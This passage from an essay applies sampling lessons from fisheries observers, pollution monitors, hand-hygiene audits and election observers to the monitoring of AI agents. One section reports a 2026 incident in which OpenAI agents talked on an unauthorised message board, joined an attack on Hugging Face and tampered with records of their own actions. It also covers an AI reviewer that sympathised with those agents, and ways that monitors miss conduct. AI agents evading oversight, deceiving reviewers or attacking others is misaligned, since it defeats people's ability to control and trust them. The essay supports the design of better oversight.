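The same 10,000 sessions would be 10% of the traffic at a smaller shop with 100,000 sessions a month, compared with 1% at the large retailer. The upper limit on the failure rate would be almost the same at both, but at the smaller shop it would allow only about 30 failures a month. A coverage percentage should therefore come with the number of sessions read. Curtis and Carretta make a similar point about fisheries, where the total amount of fishing matters as well as the percentage that observers see.

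The rule of three also assumes that each session provides new information. Suppose the monitor reads 500 sessions from each of 20 equally busy retailers. Sessions at one retailer share the same instructions and returns policy, so they tend to go right or wrong together. The 500th session from one retailer therefore adds less information than the first from another.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is zero if two sessions from the same retailer are no more alike than two from different retailers, and one if all of a retailer's sessions go the same way. With m sessions from each retailer, the effective sample size is roughly:

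n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Even a correlation of 0.01 among sessions from the same retailer reduces the 10,000 sessions to an effective sample of about 1,700 and raises the upper limit from 300 failures per million sessions to about 1,800. If each retailer's sessions all succeeded or failed together, the monitor would in effect have 20 observations, and even a sample with no failures could not rule out failure at 14% of retailers. When customers' settings cause most failures, a monitor learns more by reading a few sessions from many customers than many sessions from a few.

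Bycatch can be extremely clustered. *How Much Observer Coverage Is Enough to Adequately Estimate Bycatch?* (Babcock, Pikitch and Hudson, 2003) gives the example of purse seiners in the eastern Pacific, where a single set of the net accounted for 25% of the dolphins killed in 2001. A small sample would probably have missed that set and produced an estimate much too low. If the sample had included it, the estimate would have been far too high.

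### How much coverage is enough

Babcock, Pikitch and Hudson studied how much observer coverage is needed for a good estimate of bycatch. Oceana, where Hudson worked, funded the study. The team simulated fisheries with known bycatch, drew 500 random samples at each level of coverage, and looked for the level at which more than 90% of the samples gave an estimate within 10% of the true figure.

About 17% coverage was enough for a common species, whose bycatch weighed about a third as much as the catch the boats kept. For a rare species, at less than 0.1% of the catch, more than 50% was needed in the simulations. Rounding these results, the team recommended at least 20% coverage for common species and 50% for rare ones, unless managers could show that less would be enough.

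The coverage needed also depended heavily on the size of the fishery. A fishery with 1,000 trips a year needed 28% coverage, or 280 trips, while one with 10,000 trips needed only 3.6%, or 360 trips. Babcock and colleagues also cite French trawlers in the Celtic Sea, where observers on about 1% of the fishing produced precise estimates. WWF's criticism of 5% coverage is therefore too broad. A random 5% of a fleet that sets more than 600 million hooks a year would be a very large sample, good enough for many common species but poor evidence about rare turtles and sharks.

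Ovando, Fuller and colleagues (2025) later used data from real boats in the eastern Pacific for *Assessing Observer Coverage Levels for Estimating Total Bycatch*. Observers had recorded 38% of sets by purse seiners that can carry up to 363 tonnes of fish between 2022 and 2024, and the researchers wanted to know whether this was enough to estimate total bycatch. Larger purse seiners in the region carry an observer on every trip, so the researchers hid some of the trips in those boats' complete records and tried to estimate the total from the rest.

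Estimates from a random 34% of trips, which matched the smaller boats' coverage, were off by an average of about 10% for silky sharks and more than 100% for some thresher sharks. Rare species such as the bigeye thresher, which observers often recorded fewer than ten times a year, needed more than 80% coverage before the error came close to 25%. Babcock and colleagues had earlier recommended 50% coverage, but they described that as a minimum and used a different measure of accuracy.

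Observers were also not placed at random among the smaller boats. Every observed set came from a boat registered in Ecuador, mostly because of a voluntary programme there, and none came from the two smallest classes of boat. Ovando and colleagues repeated the test using only the larger Ecuadorian boats. Even with 95% of those boats' trips in the sample, they underestimated the total catch of silky sharks by more than 10% and of bigeye threshers by 75%. The Ecuadorian boats fished in partly different waters, so putting more observers on them could not fill the gap in coverage.

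This result matters for AI because a monitor's access is likely to be voluntary too. In the example with 20 retailers, the monitor could read every session at the 18 that cooperate and still know nothing about the two that refuse. The retailers that agree may also be those most confident in their agents. Observation can make the sample even less typical if people behave differently when watched.

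A monitor can check for this problem by comparing the observed and unobserved parts on something it can measure in both. Researchers in Australia compared the landed catch of a trawl fleet with estimates based on observed trips and found no consistent bias. Researchers in Oregon found that observed trips landed a different mix of species from unobserved ones. Babcock and colleagues recommend that every observer programme make such comparisons. An AI monitor could use payment companies' records to compare refund rates at the retailers that share their logs and those that don't. A large difference would be a warning, though similar rates would not prove that the agent treats customers equally well at both.

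### Choosing which sessions to read

A monitor can learn more from the same amount of reading by dividing sessions into groups, called strata, and reading more from the groups that interest it. Suppose the refund agent refuses 50,000 claims in its million monthly sessions. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would include about 500 of the refusals, or 1%. If the monitor instead read 5,000 refusals and 5,000 other sessions, it would cover 10% of the refusals. Its chance of seeing at least one of ten wrongful refusals of a particular kind would rise from about 10% to 65%.

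To sample refusals more heavily, the monitor needs basic data on every session so that it can find them. It must also weight the results when it estimates a total, because each refusal it reads now represents 10 others, while each of the other sessions represents 190. It will also see fewer failures of unexpected kinds in the sessions it now samples less.

Dividing a sample into too many strata leaves too few observations in each. Babcock and colleagues say that each stratum should contain at least 20 to 30. In 1999, observers on American longliners in the Atlantic sampled 420 sets, but the programme divided the fishery into 24 combinations of area and season, and only five had 30 or more observations. For the other 19, scientists had to combine data from several years or seasons. A monitor that wanted separate results for each combination of 20 retailers, three languages and two model versions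 would have 120 strata and would need at least 2,400 sessions.

### From logged sessions to recognised failures

A log covers a failure only in a limited sense if nobody reads it. Suppose the retailer logs 90% of sessions and keeps 80% of the logs until a review. Reviewers read 10% of the logs that remain and recognise 70% of the failures in them. If failures are equally likely to get through each stage, the share that reviewers find is:

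0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.05, or 5%

The retailer could advertise that it logs 90% of sessions, but its reviewers would find only one failure in twenty. If the agent revealed 20 addresses a month, the reviewers would find one on average, and none in more than a third of months. This calculation also leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time.

Under the formula, reviewing 20% of the logs instead of 10% would double the share of failures found from 5% to 10%, while logging every session would raise it to only 5.6%. Better logging would matter more if the unlogged 10% of sessions contained unusually many failures, which is plausible if the agent's crashes also stop the logging software.

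### Why parts of AI use go unobserved

Gaps in AI monitoring have several causes, and some are much easier to measure than others.

Some businesses arrange for the cloud host or developer to keep none of their prompts and answers. The host still counts their requests for billing, so it could tell a monitor what share of all requests, say 30%, left no content to review. The monitor could not assume that the missing requests resembled the rest, since hospitals, banks and law firms have the strongest reasons to ask for such terms. Even where a company keeps activity logs, privacy promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing them, as Rao and colleagues note. Some logs also contain personal data that the company cannot legally share without consent.

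A second gap arises when another company hosts the model. Amazon Web Services, for example, sends Anthropic no copies of its customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, so an evaluator inside Anthropic would not find them in the company's records. Monitoring those conversations would require separate agreements with Amazon and every other host, and probably with some of their customers. A developer that says it monitors "all traffic" may mean only the traffic on its own servers.

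Downloadable models create the largest uncertainty, because nobody knows how much they are used in total. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending the developer any record. Download counts are a poor measure of use, since one download might serve a company's million customers while a thousand others are never opened. A monitor can study businesses that volunteer, or look for traces of the model on websites and payment services, but it cannot calculate what share of all use it has seen.

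AI companies also use their own models internally, sometimes before anyone outside can. A monitor that examines only the public product will miss this use. Even Anthropic's count of 30,000 agents covered only one of its internal platforms. Companies' own monitoring can have gaps too. In 2026, outside reviewers found that some agent activity inside OpenAI could have escaped the company's monitoring, according to CNA.

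Monitoring in ordinary workplaces can also miss AI use when staff use personal accounts. If a retailer's employee pastes a difficult complaint into a chatbot on her own phone and copies the answer back to the customer, the retailer's log shows only a message from a human. Participants at workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was difficult not knowing who was using which systems, including on personal devices. An anonymous staff survey might give a rough idea of how often this happens, but a ban might just make staff less willing to admit to it.

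Gaps also appear when one agent calls another. The refund agent's log may show that it sent a photograph to an outside firm's photo-checking agent and received the reply "no damage visible". If that agent passed the photograph on to a third agent, the retailer would probably not know. If a monitor can get the logs for 80% of each company's work, and the missing parts are unrelated, it can fully trace 51% of tasks that pass through three companies and 33% of those that pass through five.

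Giving each agent an identifier that stays with its requests would help connect these records, but Rao and colleagues report that such identifiers are not yet mature or standardised. Identifiers would also create a privacy risk, because even one that contained nothing about the agent's user could expose that person if someone combined it with the times and details of the agent's actions.

These gaps can overlap. For example, a bank might run a model on another company's cloud, keep no prompts, and let the model call outside agents. Even if the bank kept its prompts, the monitor could not see what the outside agents did. The monitor also cannot add up the sizes of the gaps to get a total, because it would count the same sessions several times.

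### Crashes that the manufacturer never hears about

A regulator that cannot watch an activity directly may require companies to report what goes wrong. These reports can also have a coverage gap, as they do under US rules on automated vehicles.

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes that met specified criteria. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance systems, which steer and control the car's speed while a human driver supervises. Companies must report "if they receive notice of certain crashes" (NHTSA, 2021). Under the current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect in June 2025, the reporting deadline still runs from the time the company receives notice.

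The order defined notice broadly from the start. According to the law firm Buchalter (2023), it meant information from any source and in any form, whether or not it was complete or verified. A company could not avoid reporting by waiting for its own investigation to finish, but it did not have to report a crash it never heard about.

Suppose two manufacturers' cars each have 100 crashes that meet the criteria. One manufacturer's cars send it a signal after a collision, so it learns of 90. The other relies on customers, police and news reports, and learns of 30. If both obey the order perfectly, the first will report three times as many crashes as the second because it knew of more, so the difference wouldn't show that its cars were less safe.

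Even a complete count of crashes would need to be compared with miles driven, since a hundred crashes over 10 million miles of automated driving would be a much worse record than a hundred over a billion. Comparisons also require companies to categorize each crash correctly. NHTSA found that, under earlier versions of the order, some companies had recorded Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa, and it has been working with them to correct the data.

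Under a similar duty for AI incidents, developers that host their own models and read many of their logs would file the most reports. Developers of downloadable models would file few, even if their models caused just as much harm. The duty might also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a company that reads fewer logs would have fewer incidents to report. A regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring companies to let an independent monitor read a random sample of sessions each month, and to publish the number read and the number of failures found.

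## Review: how records become findings

Someone has to examine a log to learn anything from it. Storing the refund agent's sessions is cheap, but reading a million of them at one minute each would take about a hundred full-time staff a month.

Fisheries treat recording and review as separate decisions. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How much is enough* describes recording all fishing activity as best practice, but reviewers may then watch all of the video or only a sample. The Nature Conservancy's *Accurately estimating catch* (2025) recommends monitoring the whole fleet and reviewing a random sample of at least 20% of its fishing. Reviewers can count fish on the video, scan it for violations, or compare it with what the skipper reported. Most programmes use the last method, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Review Electronic Monitoring Data While Safeguarding Privacy* (2020).

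### The British Columbia audit

The Canadian province of British Columbia built its groundfish programme around that comparison. Groundfish live near the seabed, and the province's hook-and-line and trap boats catch about 20 important species under quotas. Before 2006, officials checked what boats landed but had no reliable way to estimate what crews threw back. Many boats had a crew of one or two, and their owners thought an observer on every trip would cost too much. Under pressure to fix the problem or lose their fishery, the fishermen helped design an alternative, which Stanley, McElderry and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring bycatch*, describe:

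1. The skipper keeps a logbook of how many fish of each species the crew caught each time it hauled in its gear, including fish it threw back.
2. Cameras record every haul.
3. When the boat unloads, independent contractors weigh the catch and count the fish of species the crew wasn't targeting.
4. Within two weeks, reviewers choose a random 10% of the trip's hauls (at least one) and count the fish on the video.
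5. If their counts match the skipper's within a set tolerance, the logbook becomes the official record for the whole trip.
6. If the counts don't match, reviewers may watch all the video from the trip at the vessel's expense and use their own figures instead. The vessel may also have to pay for an observer on its next trip.

The dock count guards against a different kind of cheating, in which a crew could log its rockfish honestly, then dump some on the way home to save quota. Boats must keep all the rockfish they catch, so a dock count well below the logbook figure suggests dumping.

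### Why a tenth of the video can be enough

Reviewing all the video would have cost far more than the audit. Archipelago Marine Research (2011), the programme's monitoring contractor, cites a 2011 paper by Stanley and others for the cost of the audit and how much more the alternatives would cost. The table applies those percentages and multiplies the daily costs by the fleet's 11,545 days at sea, a figure from Environmental Defense Fund's *Fisheries Monitoring Roadmap*.

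| Method | Cost per day at sea (Canadian dollars) | Share of the catch's value | Whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook audit | About $200 | 3% | $2.3 million |
| Review of all video | About $500 | 7.5% | $5.8 million |
| Observer on every trip | About $800 | 12% | $9.2 million |

Full review would have made fishing uneconomical for many of the boats. On these figures, it would cost a vessel roughly $2,600 extra for an average trip of about nine days. It also wouldn't have helped reviewers distinguish rockfish species that look alike on video. The skipper has the fish in his hands, and the audit gives him a reason to count them carefully. Stanley and colleagues compare the audit to a police speed trap, which discourages speeding without timing every car.

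Counts of yelloweye rockfish, a species of particular concern, agreed very closely. In the 2008–09 season, reviewers examined 2,968 of the fleet's 24,916 hauls and counted 8,101 yelloweye, while the skippers had logged 8,099 for the same hauls. Across the whole fleet, the logbook total was 72,384 and the dock count was 72,152. Scaling up the video counts alone gave a similar total of 71,666, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 52,000 to 94,000. The same hours of viewing therefore gave a much more precise total as a check on the logbooks than they would have as a sample on their own.

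Skippers could still exploit the tolerances. One who left 5% of his fish out of the logbook and dumped another 5% before landing might pass both checks. The close match in the yelloweye counts suggests this was rare. Fishermen on the design team also said that passing the audit was hard enough with an honest count. However, two of the four people who wrote this assessment worked for the fisheries department and one for Archipelago. A later thesis, *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates*, examined four other species and found the catch data good in most cases, but it identified non-random sampling as a weakness and noted possible uncertainty in the video counts.

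Reviewers also couldn't check every trip. In 2008–09, 6% of trips received no video review, and 9% fell short of the 10% target, down from 15% in the first year. Equipment failed, slime covered lenses, and some skippers neglected to switch the system on, especially in the early years. If a skipper can spoil the video whenever he has something to hide, the sample is no longer random, so Stanley and colleagues recommend looking for vessels whose footage is repeatedly unusable.

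A similar audit could work for the refund agent. Each month the retailer would declare why the agent refused each claim, and the monitor would compare a random share of these declarations with the photographs and the returns policy. Too many mismatches would trigger a full review at the retailer's expense. The retailer must not know in advance which claims the monitor will check, and the monitor needs records that the retailer cannot alter. Even then, an audit of 10% of claims would be much better at detecting repeated false reporting than at detecting a single serious failure.

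### When almost every alarm is false

To find rare failures, companies usually run an automated detector over every session. Suppose 100 of the refund agent's million monthly sessions are harmful. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is:

90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

Spending ten minutes on each flagged session would take about 1,680 hours a month, which is more than ten full-time jobs. A reviewer who has dismissed a hundred false alarms in a row may also start to dismiss real ones.

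The detector would be much more useful for a common problem. If 10,000 of the million sessions were harmful, it would produce 9,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be correct. A company that reports only that its detector "catches 90% of harmful sessions" leaves out what a reviewer most needs to know, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Ghanem and Al-Bander want auditors who have measured their own performance to publish the rate of false flags beside the rate of detection, because a detector could reach a 100% detection rate by flagging everything.

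One remedy is to add a slower, more careful check between the detector and the human reviewers. Suppose a larger AI model reads each flagged session together with the order and the photograph, then passes 90% of the harmful sessions and 5% of the harmless ones to the reviewers.

| | Harmful sessions kept | Harmless sessions kept | Share of alarms that are right | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
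| Detector alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 1,680 hours |
| Detector and second check | 81 | 500 | 14% | 97 hours |

One person could now read every remaining case in a month. If each AI check cost ten cents, checking the whole batch would cost about $1,000. But the second check also discards nine harmful sessions, and it cannot recover the ten that the detector never flagged, so 19 out of 100 are missed.

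These figures also assume that the model does not repeat the detector's mistakes. If it kept half of the false alarms for the same reasons the detector raised them, about 5,000 would remain, and people would need almost 850 hours to read them.

Anthropic's internal monitoring narrows 100,000 flagged transcripts a week to about 50 cases for people to review. That saves a great deal of reading, but an outsider would also need to know how many serious cases the automated stage discards.

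### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about how they reached their findings.

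Investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The investigators first had to find out how much of the evidence they had. On their second visit, they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They picked 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author of only three of these. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time they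 traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to a likely author.

The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far more than the reviewers could read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take one person some 50 hours to read. At a million tokens each, the transcripts would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read.

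The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These analysis agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators lacked time to read much of the output from some searches, including the final one for attempts to evade security checks. They read many messages themselves, but an analysis agent had usually picked out the transcript passages they read.

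Wijk and colleagues give three reasons to be cautious about this work:

- **Mistakes.** One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed agents that had tampered with records of their own actions.
- **Sympathy.** GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis agent described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. When the investigators had another agent check the case, it replied that the first account might have made the behaviour sound too worrying.
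- **Possible dishonesty.** GPT-5.6 Sol was itself responsible for about 5% of the activity in the incident. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have.

Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the analysis agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The team thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but said an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

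Some findings are therefore firmer than others. The team counted the messages in a copy of the message board and sorted them with fixed text patterns. The estimate of 700 attackers depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts. Conclusions about the agents' motives depend even more on which passages the analysis agents selected and how they summarised them.

OpenAI also had considerable influence over the investigation and the published report. It set the period under investigation and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, including one it had asked to add. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It allowed the published report to quote only 30 extracts from the agents' reasoning. The private version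 had more than 100, and the published report paraphrases some of the others.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. They also admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but they stand by their findings.

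### Reviewers with the same blind spots

GPT-5.6 Sol's sympathy for the agents it was reviewing illustrates a wider problem. A reviewer built on the same model as the system it reviews may accept the same bad arguments. If hidden text in a photograph causes the refund agent to approve a claim, it may also cause a reviewer running a copy of that model to report that the approval was correct.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three aspects. An audit's overall grade is its lowest score, because a failure in any one aspect can produce a false all-clear. The last column applies their scale to the Hugging Face investigation, which they don't grade themselves.

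| Aspect | Grade 0 | Grade 3 | Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The system or its operators review themselves | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | About 2: outside organisations, with access by agreement |
| Which AI components the auditor shares with the system | The same model, tools and hosting | No shared AI model, and fixed checks that others can repeat | 0 or 1 for the AI analysis |
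| Who could have altered the evidence | The system, which wrote its own account | Nobody, short of breaking into protected hardware | 1: OpenAI supplied the records |

The investigation would therefore score 0 or 1 overall, even though its human members worked for outside organisations and took no fee. Findings the human members checked by reading the original records would score higher on shared components, because a human reader shares none with the model.

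Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose verdicts were worth only about two independent votes. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' mistakes. If each of two reviewers misses a share p of faults, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

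Two reviewers who each miss 10% of faults would together miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.44, they would together miss about 5%, so adding the second reviewer would halve the misses instead of cutting them by 90%. That correlation comes from a panel of judges scoring text, and nobody has shown that it applies to audits.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal audit using an AI agent from the same model family would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on values they chose for their model, and other plausible values give results from 2% to 16%. It therefore illustrates their argument but does not measure how real audits perform.

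### Different models, planted cases and human checks

The simplest remedy is to use a model from another developer as the reviewer. It would probably not share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases, but it may still make errors on the same cases. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an old experiment with ordinary software in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than chance would predict. Confidentiality may be another obstacle, since OpenAI is unlikely to want to send an unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor's servers. Investigators could avoid this by running a downloadable model on OpenAI's premises.

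A monitor can answer some questions without AI. A short program can check whether each refund matches the price of the order, and anyone can run it again and get the same answer. It shares no model with the refund agent, but it finds only the faults its programmer thought of.

Planted test cases measure how much a reviewer misses, which random checks can't do well when harm is rare. In the refund example, the detector missed ten harmful sessions among almost 990,000 that it didn't flag, and a random sample of a thousand of those would have only a 1% chance of including even one. The monitor could instead add 200 invented harmful sessions to the records. If the reviewer flagged 180 of them, its true detection rate for such cases would probably lie between about 85% and 93%. Planted harmless sessions would measure its false alarms in the same way. The invented sessions have to look real, because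 an AI reviewer that recognised them as a test might examine them more carefully. They also can't represent kinds of harm that nobody has imagined yet.

The Hugging Face investigators checked one part of their AI-assisted work against known answers. The transcripts didn't show when each action had happened, so the team estimated the times from clues in the text, then asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions. The estimates were accurate to within a few minutes, but the team had no known answers for checking its interpretation of the agents' motives.

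Judgements of that kind need human spot checks. The checker should read the original record before the AI's summary, because a summary that leaves out the deception will look consistent. She should also check cases the AI dismissed as well as those it flagged. The monitor could borrow the British Columbia rule and set a limit on disagreements in advance. If a batch exceeded the limit, all of it would go to a different model or to human reviewers. It also matters who pays for this second review, since a monitor on a fixed budget has a reason to overlook disagreements.

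How much spot checks can show depends on how many are done. If a person re-reads 50 randomly chosen verdicts and agrees with all of them, up to about 6% of the AI's verdicts could still be wrong, by the rule of three.

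## Conduct that changes under observation

Even an accurate review covers only recorded conduct, and people may act differently because they know they are being recorded. Suppose the retailer knows that an independent monitor reads the refund agent's sessions on the first Monday of every month. The agent has been wrongly refusing 50 claims a day. The retailer could permanently correct the agent's instructions, have extra staff check refusals only on those Mondays, or send doubtful claims to a telephone line that the monitor doesn't cover, where staff keep refusing them.

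| The retailer's response | Wrongful refusals the monitor counts on the Monday | True number that Monday | True number on other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the instructions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adds checks on monitored days | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Moves doubtful claims to the telephone | 10 | 50 | 50 |

Correcting the instructions is the response that monitoring is meant to produce. The other two responses bias the monitor's data, and the monitor couldn't tell from its own count which one had occurred. To find out, it would need measurements taken with a separate instrument on days or in places it doesn't cover. Researchers in several other fields have made such measurements.

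### Air pollution on unmonitored days

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitoring sites to decide whether each county meets national limits on airborne particles. A county that fails faces stricter rules for its factories and may lose federal money for roads. Many sites draw air through filters that staff must collect and analyse by hand. To save money, the EPA let many of these sites run only one day in six and published the calendar in advance.

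In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 every morning and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Monitoring followed a six-day cycle, which falls on every day of the week in turn, so ordinary patterns of traffic and work should not line up with it.

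Near sites that monitored one day in six, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another. The same calendar made no difference near sites that ran every day, or near more than 800 monitors for other pollutants that had no legal limit to enforce. When the EPA retired a one-day-in-six site, the gap there disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days the site used to cover. Polluters had therefore been cutting back on monitored days, with little sign that they made up for it on the others.

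The gap was much larger than average in counties close to a penalty. It exceeded 7% in months after a county's fine-particle level had gone above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If a 7% gap lasted all year and applied equally at ground level, a county with a true average of 15.8 would record about 14.9 and appear to comply.

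Local governments probably contributed to this, since they knew the recent readings and individual factories usually did not. They can also issue public warnings and ask residents to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings cannot explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which often have spare capacity and can more easily choose which days to run.

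### Hand washing in sight of an auditor

Hospitals often send auditors to watch whether staff clean their hands. In *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (the Hawthorne effect is another name for the observer effect), Srigley and colleagues (2014) checked such audits against electronic records of soap and hand rub use. For eight months, a tracking system in two units of a teaching hospital recorded the auditors' movements and each use of a dispenser.

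| Hallway dispensers | Uses per dispenser per hour |
|---|---|
| In an auditor's sight | 3.75 |
| Out of sight at the same time | 1.48 |
| The same dispensers, 1–5 minutes before the auditor arrived | 1.50 |
| The same dispensers, a week earlier | 1.07 |

The jump came after the auditor arrived, so auditors had not simply chosen busy moments. Inside patients' rooms, use did not change significantly.

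The effect also fades quickly. *Out of sight, out of mind*, by Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, studied two transplant wards in Toronto in 2018 and 2019. Staff used the dispensers in the room nearest an auditor 9.86 times an hour, compared with 3.98 otherwise, and the increase lasted no more than an hour after the auditor left. A hospital that audited each ward for an hour a week would therefore get an hour or two of better hygiene and a misleading figure for the rest of the week.

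*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an electronic system in a São Paulo intensive care unit that recorded both dispenser use and the occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands, which dispenser counts alone do not show. Human observers recorded compliance of 56% in one phase of the study and 65% in the next. With no observer present, the electronic system recorded 40%. Part of that difference may not be due to observation, because the system also ran at night, when staffing and workload differ.

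### Fishing trips with and without an observer

A fishing crew has more to lose than a nurse from what an observer writes down. In New England, groups of boats have fished for cod, haddock and similar species under tradeable quotas since 2010. Officials use the discards on observed trips to estimate discards on all other trips, and they count the estimate against the quota. A captain can lower the estimate by fishing where there is less unwanted catch, or with different gear, whenever an observer is aboard. He may also come home sooner because carrying an observer costs money.

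Observed trips can also differ from unobserved ones because of how observers are assigned, which fisheries scientists call a deployment effect. If a programme sends more observers to large offshore boats, observed trips will land more fish even if no captain changes anything. *Review of methodologies for detecting an observer effect in commercial fisheries data* (Duarte and Cadrin, 2024) tried several published tests on a simulated fleet of 100 boats. When observer coverage favoured boats with large or small catches, a simple comparison of average landings falsely detected an observer effect at least 75% of the time.

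Benoît and Allard published a better method in 2009. It measures the difference in catch between an observed trip and an unobserved trip by the same boat just before or after it. The same comparison between pairs of that boat's unobserved trips shows how much catches vary anyway. If a boat's landings usually change by about a tonne between trips, with rises as common as falls, but mostly drop by three tonnes when an observer comes aboard, the captain is probably fishing differently.

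In the simulations, this method reliably detected changes as small as 12%, and favouring certain boats didn't distort its results. It failed when observers covered most trips, because few boats then made enough unobserved trips in a row for the comparison.

Duarte and Cadrin also applied five tests to real landings by New England trawlers in the year to March 2019, when observers were on 14% of trips. Four tests, including both versions of the paired method, showed no significant effect. The fifth, a statistical model that allows for differences between boats, estimated that observed trips landed 38% less.

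One possible reason for the disagreement is how the model handled trips that landed no groundfish. The model used the logarithm of landings, and because zero has no logarithm, the researchers entered about a thousandth of a pound for those trips. This made an empty trip count as a million times smaller than one that landed 1,000 pounds. If a typical trip landed 1,000 pounds, an extra 3.5% of observed trips landing none would be enough to produce the 38% fall. The data therefore don't settle whether there is an observer effect in this fishery.

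The error in estimates of discards and total catch also depends on what the captain changes when an observer is aboard. In simulations in *Beyond the observer's gaze* (Duarte, 2026), if a crew's only change was to throw back fewer fish, the discard estimate was too low but the total catch estimate was hardly affected. If the crew fished in a different place or with different gear, both estimates were wrong. One remedy in the dissertation is a reference fleet, a group of boats that carry cameras or take part in research and have less reason to behave differently on observed trips. Managers of the New England fishery chose another remedy in 2021, when they raised their target to monitoring every trip, with either an observer or cameras.

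### Voter registration in Ghana

In all three of these fields, the main concern was temporary improvement in conduct. In elections, a party can instead move its misconduct to places without observers. Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, designed an experiment to detect this during voter registration in Ghana in 2008. Officials had no reliable way to check people's identities, and parties bused supporters to registration centres. The Electoral Commission expected about 800,000 new voters and registered nearly 2 million.

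If the researchers had simply compared places with and without observers, displaced registrations would have distorted the result. They therefore randomised twice:

1. They chose 13 constituencies at random to receive observers and 26 similar ones to receive none.
2. Within the 13, they picked about a quarter of the electoral areas (the smaller districts that make up a constituency) for observers to visit.

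The researchers compared observed areas, unobserved areas in the same constituencies, and areas in constituencies with no observers from the experiment. They also counted how many observed areas lay within 5 kilometres of each area. The number of registered voters in the 868 areas had grown by an average of 26% since 2004.

The results show all three responses. In constituencies with observers, registration grew by 4.1 percentage points less even in areas that no observer was assigned to visit, which suggests that parties became generally more careful. This estimate is the least certain of the three, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about 9% of the time. Growth was a further 3.5 points lower in the observed areas. But each observed area within 5 kilometres raised an area's growth by 2.7 points, as one would expect if party agents sent their buses to the next centre.

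An unobserved area with one observed neighbour was therefore only 1.4 points below an area in a constituency without observers. Anyone who used such areas to show what happens without observers would have mistaken displaced registrations for normal ones. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that the observers still helped overall, because the 13 constituencies would have had 4,600 more registrations without them.

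These figures measure registrations, and some of the people observers deterred may have been eligible to vote. Officials who reported a visit were about as likely to say they asked for identification (60%) as those who reported none (56%), which suggests that observers did not make officials stricter. Stricter officials also would not explain why registrations rose nearby.

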